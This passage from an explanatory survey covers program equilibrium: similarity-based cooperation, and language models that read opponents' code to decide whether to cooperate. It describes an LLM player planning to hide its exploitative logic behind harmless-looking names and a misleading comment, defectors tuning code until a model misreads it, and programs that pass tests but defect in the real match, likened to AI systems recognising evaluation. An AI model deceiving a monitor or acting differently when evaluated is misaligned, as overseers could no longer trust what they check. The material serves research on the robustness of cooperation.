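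If the organiser may choose any rule for computing the difference, the equilibria support the same outcomes as in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. The proof uses a rule that returns 0 for one intended pair of programs and 1 after any deviation, however slight. The organiser is then doing the exact-match test that CliqueBot does itself, so the theorem doesn't show that small edits are harmless.

A second theorem covers more natural measures, which give copies the lowest readings, treat the two players alike, and let a player play any strategy while appearing as different from the opponent as possible. With such a measure, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. Roughly, this is because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's program. The theorem therefore excludes unequal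 outcomes such as the one in Tennenholtz's setting that gives one player 2.5 and the other 0.5.

### Training networks to use the signal

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They replaced C and D with two fixed mathematical functions, each with ten inputs and three outputs. A network's output could lie near either function or between them, and the payoffs depended on how close it came to each. Mutual cooperation paid −1 and mutual defection −5. Each network had 8,964 parameters and received the difference reading as an extra input, calculated as the average distance between the two networks' outputs on 50 test inputs, plus noise.

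The two networks were trained in turn, each to do as well as possible against the other. All 26 runs from random starting points ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. As long as one network doesn't cooperate more when the two are more similar, the other gains nothing by cooperating.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated networks. They then used the same alternating training as before, and 26 of these runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The networks had cooperated almost fully before the alternating training and became less cooperative during it.

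To check that these were equilibria, the researchers made 10,000 small random changes to each trained network. In all but one of the successful runs, no change improved the network's payoff. This is good evidence that small deviations aren't profitable, but the test didn't cover networks redesigned to exploit the signal.

### Scores that measure nothing

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that this work takes the difference signal as given and leaves open how to measure it. They gave nine language models a Prisoner's Dilemma and a similarity score from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell to zero at higher scores.

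A player who changes a ThresholdBot also changes the measured similarity, but a model that has already received its score can defect without lowering it, so the incentives differ. Many of the models reasoned that a similar player would probably make the same choice, much as Rapoport had argued about rational people. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise.

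A similarity score can't deter defection if it doesn't depend on the programs. Oesterheld and colleagues make the same point about tags, which are labels that players choose separately from their programs. A defector can choose any tag, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium outcome.

### Distance between texts and distance between behaviours

A useful measure has to reflect what the programs do. TitForTatBot, one of the eight programs in Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, shows how far the text can mislead:

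```
if run(opponent, CooperateBot) == "C":
    return "C"
else:
    return "D"
```

A simple syntax tree for these lines has ten nodes: `if`, `==`, `run`, `opponent`, `CooperateBot`, the `"C"` in the condition, and two `return` nodes with one action each. The edit distance between two trees is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one into the other. Duclaux and colleagues divide this number by the size of the larger tree. Their behavioural distance counts the opponents in a fixed list against which two programs act differently.

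| Change to TitForTatBot | Edit distance between trees | Behavioural distance, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| An extra space or a comment | 0 | 0 |
| Another name for `opponent` | 0.1 | 0 |
| `"C"` and `"D"` exchanged after `return` | 0.2 | 8 |
| The single line `return run(opponent, CooperateBot)` | 0.7 | 0 |

Swapping the two returned actions relabels only two nodes but reverses the program's action against every opponent. The one-line version always acts the same as the original, but producing it takes seven edits, one to relabel `if` as `return` and six to delete other nodes. A bot that accepted tree distances up to 0.5 would accept the reversed program and reject the one-line version.

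Behavioural distance handles this example correctly, but it varies with the list of opponents. Bounded FairBot and its mirror image, CupodBot, act differently against only two of the eight programs. Both differences depend on the simulations' unproved assumption about failed searches. Under the opposite assumption the distance is 0, even though CupodBot is exploitable and bounded FairBot isn't.

### Eight programs with a blurred view of each other

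Duclaux and colleagues used both distances to study what happens when programs have only partial information about their opponents. Each program receives a belief, which is a list of probabilities for the eight programs that the opponent might be. A program at distance d from the real opponent gets a probability proportional to e^(−d/T), so closer programs get higher probabilities. A higher "temperature" T spreads the probabilities more evenly. At T = 2, for example, a program at behavioural distance 2 gets a probability about 37% as large as the real opponent's.

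The transparency level t puts the two kinds of belief on a common scale. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information. If an opponent is picked at random, and a program is then picked at random according to the belief about that opponent, the second pick reveals some of the three bits about the first. The average share revealed is t, which ranges from 0, when the second pick reveals nothing, to 1, when it identifies the opponent.

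Each program also has a caution level α. It works out what it would do against each candidate and plays C if the candidates it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α. Suppose bounded FairBot assigns a 70% probability to its opponent being another bounded FairBot and 30% to its being DefectBot. It cooperates if α = 0.5 and defects if α = 0.8. Bounded FairBot is no longer guaranteed to avoid exploitation in this setting, since its opponent may be DefectBot.

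For each α, the researchers raised t in steps of 0.01 and looked for the first level at which some equilibrium has full cooperation:

| Caution α | Threshold with behavioural beliefs | Threshold with syntactic beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change is abrupt. With behavioural beliefs and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection, but at t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural beliefs, where they cycled among four programs, with mutual cooperation in about 20% of matches.

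Much of this sharpness probably comes from the decision rule. The probabilities shift smoothly as t rises, but a program's action flips when the total passes α. ThresholdBot also has a cut-off, but the noise in its reading makes the change gradual.

The thresholds may also be due more to caution than to missing information. The real opponent always has distance 0 and so gets the highest probability in the program's belief. At any t above 0, a program that acted only on the most likely candidate would identify its opponent every time. Duclaux and colleagues mention other ways of combining the probabilities but don't test them.

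The experiment shows that these eight programs can cooperate without full transparency, but they might not if a ninth were added. The new program could exploit the others, and it would also change the beliefs and the behavioural distances. The library contains no edited copies, so the results don't directly measure tolerance of edits. It also contains no program designed to resemble bounded FairBot and defect. The single thresholds depend on the unproved assumption about failed searches. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation at the higher caution levels also appears in some ranges of low transparency, disappears as transparency increases, and then returns.

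### Deviations that the signal misses

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a theorem that applies to programs designed to fool a signal. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program the player might submit, any signal that program might receive and any action, there is another program that plays that action on that signal and gives the opponent's program the same signal as the first program does.

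If both players have undetectable deviations and choose their programs without randomising, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the base game. Suppose two programs in equilibrium play the actions a₁ and a₂. Player 1 can substitute a program that looks the same but plays a best reply to a₂. Player 2's program receives the same signal as before, so it still plays a₂. The substitution can't be profitable in equilibrium, so a₁ must already be a best reply to a₂. The same argument applies to Player 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only best reply is D, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

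Suppose each program's only input is its opponent's actions against a fixed list of test programs. A player can then submit a program that behaves well against everything on the list and defects in the real match. Duclaux and colleagues note that such tests deter defection only if a program can't distinguish them from the real match, and they compare programs that can to AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

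A signal that tolerates edits has to treat some different programs alike. As with normal forms, this is safe only if those programs all cooperate in the match. A graded signal lets the players respond to a suspicious edit by cooperating less instead of stopping entirely, but the reduction has to be large enough to make defection unprofitable.

Switching from C to D raises a player's payoff by a third of what the opponent's cooperation adds, so defection is deterred only if an edit that turns C into D lowers the opponent's probability of cooperating by at least a third. Suppose this probability falls in proportion to tree distance, and that a program with ten nodes can be made to defect by relabelling two of them. A distance of 0.2 must then lower the probability by a third. At that rate, renaming a variable that appears once lowers it by a sixth, and a harmless rewrite at distance 0.7 reduces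 it to zero.

Longer programs make the problem worse. If relabelling two nodes out of 1,000 can turn C into D, a distance of 0.002 must reduce cooperation by a third, so cooperation reaches zero at 0.006, or six relabelled nodes. Renaming a single variable could relabel that many.

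## Language models as readers of the opponent's code

A human programmer who compares two programs doesn't count the edits between them, but reads both and works out what each will do. A language model can attempt the same, and a bot can act on its answer:

```
def ReaderBot(opponent):
    answer = ask_model(question, my_source, opponent)
    if answer == "yes":
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

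Here `question` is "Will the second program play C against the first?", and `ask_model` sends it to one particular model along with the source code of both programs. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) expects a practical entry in a program game today to work roughly like this.

ReaderBot doesn't need the programs' source code to match, so it might tolerate anything from an added space to a translation into JavaScript. But its language model also receives the comments and variable names, which don't affect how the program runs. A superficial change could therefore switch the model's answer from "yes" to "no", or the reverse.

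### Predicting cooperation from code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether models can make such predictions. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 Python programs from Axelrod, a public library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model reads one program, 76 lines long on average, and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They check the prediction by running the program.

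Twelve models read each program in three versions. The masked version has no comments, and its class names (such as `TitForTat`) give nothing away. The obfuscated version also replaces the names of functions and variables with meaningless strings. These are some of the results:

| Model | Prompt | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Answer only | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
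| DeepSeek-V3 | Step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Step by step | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B) | Answer only | 68.5% | 66.4% | 49.8% |
| Mistral Small | Answer only | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Masking made little difference to accuracy. Obfuscation lowered the accuracy of the three strongest models in the table by 1 to 5 percentage points, but it lowered GPT-4.1 Nano's by 13 and Qwen 2.5 Coder's by 19. Mistral Small was less accurate than a coin toss when it had to answer at once, but reached 79.7% on the original programs when it reasoned step by step. The models were less accurate on the 85 programs that use randomness.

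ReaderBot's task is harder than the one in SPARC, where the programs mostly respond to earlier moves and the model never has to predict how a program will react to the model's own verdict. SPARC also gives CooperateBot and tit-for-tat the same label, since both cooperate with a cooperator. Even so, the best model was wrong about one program in eight. The library is public, so the models may also have seen these strategies in training.

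### Programs that models write against each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs for repeated games. A match had ten stages. At each stage, both players wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds. The players then read each other's code before writing new programs.

The programs submitted in this work couldn't call a model, although Glass cites it as a study of bots like ReaderBot. Kimi K2 read the program its opponent had used at the previous stage, not the one it was about to face. Only Kimi K2's Python program could inspect the opponent's current code, for example by searching for particular words.

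The researchers gave players one of three objectives: to maximise their score by any means, to maximise it cooperatively and without deception, or to maximise it using deception where that helped. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified the strategies. Cooperative players mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program and sometimes copied its logic. Deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents most often, but didn't score much more than them.

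In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler from stage to stage and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. They inspected the opponent's code most at the first stage and later relied on the opponent's past moves. A one-shot game has no past moves, so these matches give little evidence about whether such programs would cooperate based on the code alone.

In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. The programs became more complex in this game, and the pure score-maximisers took over the population in simulated evolution. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. However, the simulation compares only three objectives, while a program equilibrium requires that neither player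 can gain by switching to any other program.

One deceptive player in the Coin Game planned to disguise a search through its opponent's replies as a simple rule, using harmless-looking names and a misleading comment. The final program ran the search but had no comments, because the coding instructions prohibited them. A misleading comment would not have changed how the program ran, but it might have fooled a model reading the code.

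Another experiment tested something closer to a replacement for CliqueBot. Pairs of players using DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation. Independently written CliqueBots would almost certainly have defected throughout.

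Code similarity may not explain this success. The prompt included advice to start with cooperation and fall back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat, which would produce the same pattern without comparing code. It also included a suggestion to cooperate with very short programs, which include DefectBot.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini write a reply to the opponent's code and improve it using error messages and scores. It quickly found the best joint outcome in three games where both players receive the same payoff. Results fluctuated in a more complex game where two players have to collect food together. None of these games gives a player a reason to mislead the other, so they don't show how easily an opponent could exploit a model that reads its code.

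### Strategies in plain language

Glass replaces the programs with short documents in English. One player, the dictator, can either split a sum of 60 equally or take all of it. A language model makes this choice by applying the dictator's document to the recipient's.

Claude Opus 4.6 decided all 81 pairings of nine strategies, including each strategy with itself. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision in 79 of the pairings and Claude Fable 5 in 78. Mirror, which shares exactly when the recipient would share with it, had the highest total, and the strategy that always takes everything had the lowest.

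Two Mirrors face the same ambiguity as two players who each adopt "I cooperate if the other cooperates", because mutual sharing and mutual taking both fit their documents. The model chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the model and not to the strategies. Two ReaderBots have the same problem, since either "yes" or "no" is correct if both models give that answer. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, but whether two ReaderBots cooperate depends on what their models tend to assume.

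Glass argues that a model's judgement makes cooperation robust to paraphrase, though the model will occasionally misread a document. The tournament doesn't test this, because each strategy has only one wording. The agreement between models shows that the decisions aren't specific to one model, but all three might change their answers if a document were reworded.

The wording did cause one kind of failure. Claude Fable 5's safety filters blocked eight pairings, all involving the same harmless document, and another model had to replace Fable. ReaderBot would need a rule for such refusals. Playing D is the safe choice, but then an innocent phrase that triggers the filters could end cooperation.

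### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Tests outside program games show how much a model's predictions can depend on the form of the code. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked 14 models for the exact output of short Python functions on a given input. They then changed the functions in two ways. One version replaced the names with common but irrelevant ones from real software projects. The other swapped operands and blocks of code, exchanged one type of loop for another, and added code with no effect.

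| Model | Original | Rewritten | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6% | 57.9% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 66.1% | 61.7% | 61.3% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did equally well on the original functions, but new names alone lowered GPT-5.2's score by more than 23 points. The prompt asked for an answer without explanation, and the models ran on default settings, so GPT-5.2 might do better with more reasoning. Newer models may also be less sensitive to such changes.

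GPT-5.2's accuracy on the unchanged functions also fell from 99% to 76% when the researchers added instructions to track data types and errors. This may be because the model had seen the published problems in training and partly remembered the answers. If so, a similar model reading an opponent's code in a program game might recognise the FairBot from a well-known paper but misjudge an edited copy.

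Average accuracy across the models also fell with longer computations, from 59% when running the function involved at most one decision, such as an `if` or another pass through a loop, to 34% when it involved more than 27. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception. GPT-5.2 predicted only 15% of the errors that would stop a function from running, though this rose to 81% when the prompt mentioned errors.

*Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) reports separate results for each kind of change on four small models: CodeGemma, GraniteCode, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. The models correctly predicted between 24% and 33% of the original programs' outputs.

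| Change to the code | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Renaming variables | +1.8 to +11.0 |
| Swapping the two branches of an `if` | −7.2 to −12.9 |
| Mirroring expressions | −9.1 to −15.5 |
| Converting loops to another type | −11.5 to −18.4 |
| Writing out a loop's repeated steps | −17.2 to −24.5 |

Renaming helped these models but hurt GPT-5.2. An average can also hide gains on some answers and losses on others. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two models on writing formal statements about hardware designs. Renaming raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy by 9.8 points, but 19.5% of its previously correct answers became wrong. Adding redundant brackets, which a syntax tree leaves out, made 27.0% of its correct answers wrong, and 21.8% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's.

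There is less evidence about spacing and comments. *EditLord* (2025), a study of models that edit code, removed both and also gave variables long random names. Each change alone rarely affected the output much, so the researchers combined them. The small effects are reassuring, but ReaderBot acts on a single yes-or-no answer, which even a small shift in the model's judgement could reverse.

### What a wrong answer costs

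Suppose each of two ReaderBots gets a "yes" about the other with probability *a*. On average, each gains 3*a* from the other's cooperation and loses *a* by cooperating, for a net payoff of 2*a*, or 1.8 if *a* = 0.9.

Suppose Player 2 submits a program that always defects, and Player 1's model misclassifies it as a cooperator with probability b. Player 2 gets 3b on average, so Player 2 gains nothing by defecting as long as b is at most 2a/3. With a = 0.9, the limit is 0.6.

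This condition is harder to meet than it may sound, because it has to hold for every program that defects. Player 2's programmer can find out from ReaderBot's code which model it uses and test many versions of a defecting program on that model before the game. Even if the model has a high average score on ordinary programs, there may be a few defecting programs that it misreads nearly every time.

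Mistakes about honest programs also affect the players' incentives. If the model always recognises CooperateBot, a player can get 2 by submitting it, instead of 1.8 by submitting ReaderBot. The other player could then gain by switching to DefectBot. In Glass's game, where extra money matters less to a player who already has a lot, a player loses about five times as much by being mistaken for an exploiter as by sharing by mistake. Players therefore have a strong reason to write strategies that a model can easily classify.

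A model that always gives the same answer to the same text can still give different answers to different wordings of the same program. A programmer, honest or dishonest, could reword a program until the model accepts it.

### Combining a model with other methods

FairBot's proofs guarantee that the opponent will cooperate, provided the proof system is sound, while ReaderBot only predicts what the opponent will do. But ReaderBot is faster. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, a call to a model typically took between a few seconds and a minute, far less time than searching through every possible proof. ReaderBot also avoids the chains of simulations that ε-grounded FairBot starts, and it may be able to read a language for which it has no interpreter. However, names and comments may affect ReaderBot's prediction, whereas they don't affect the result when a bot runs the opponent's code.

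A language model can read an opponent's strategy only if it is written in code or words. Lin and colleagues point out that a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers, which another network can't readily interpret. A program can still simulate such an opponent.

FairBot cooperates after any rewrite that its proof system can prove harmless. Lin et al. and Glass are therefore too sweeping when they describe the proof-based approach as brittle to changes in a program's text.

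ReaderBot could borrow from the other designs by sending the model normal forms of both programs, with comments removed and variables numbered. Changes to comments, variable names or layout then couldn't affect the verdict. SPARC suggests that strong models would lose only a few points of accuracy without the original names. But quoted text and code that never runs would remain, and either could mislead the model.

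A model could also look for proofs instead of giving verdicts. Duclaux and colleagues expect more complex games to need increasingly automated proof search. If a checker such as Lean verified each proof before the bot played C, the bot would be as safe as FairBot. Misleading comments could make the model miss a proof but couldn't make the checker accept an invalid one.

Two such bots might still fail to cooperate with each other, because each would have to prove that the other's model will find a proof, and it may be impossible to prove this about a large neural network. The bots could run bounded FairBot's full search whenever the model fails. Critch's theorem would then apply again, but the bots would have to run the full search against every DefectBot.

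### An experiment on layout

No study seems to have varied the layout of programs and then had a language model read them in a program game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner changed names and comments, but only in their benchmark, and the other tests of edited code didn't involve games.

An experimenter could test how superficial changes affect ReaderBot's choices in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, using a fixed language model. The opponents would include programs that cooperate with ReaderBot, programs that defect against it, and other ReaderBots. The experimenter would make many copies of each opponent, each with one kind of change, ranging from different spacing to translation into another programming language. Copies with harmless comments would be grouped separately from copies with misleading ones. The experimenter would also have to check that each edited copy still plays the same action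 against ReaderBot as the original.

A model may give different answers to the same question, so the experimenter should also submit each unedited program many times. Layout matters if reformatted copies get a different verdict more often than exact copies do. The results should list changes from "yes" to "no", which lose cooperation, separately from changes from "no" to "yes", which expose ReaderBot to exploitation. If none of 1,000 reformatted copies changed a stable verdict, the true rate of such changes would probably be below 0.3%.

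A further round would test what a determined opponent could achieve, which random edits wouldn't show. One team would get a fixed number of attempts to find a version of a defecting program that the model accepts. If the model accepted that version more than 2a/3 of the time, the program's author would earn more by defecting than by submitting ReaderBot.
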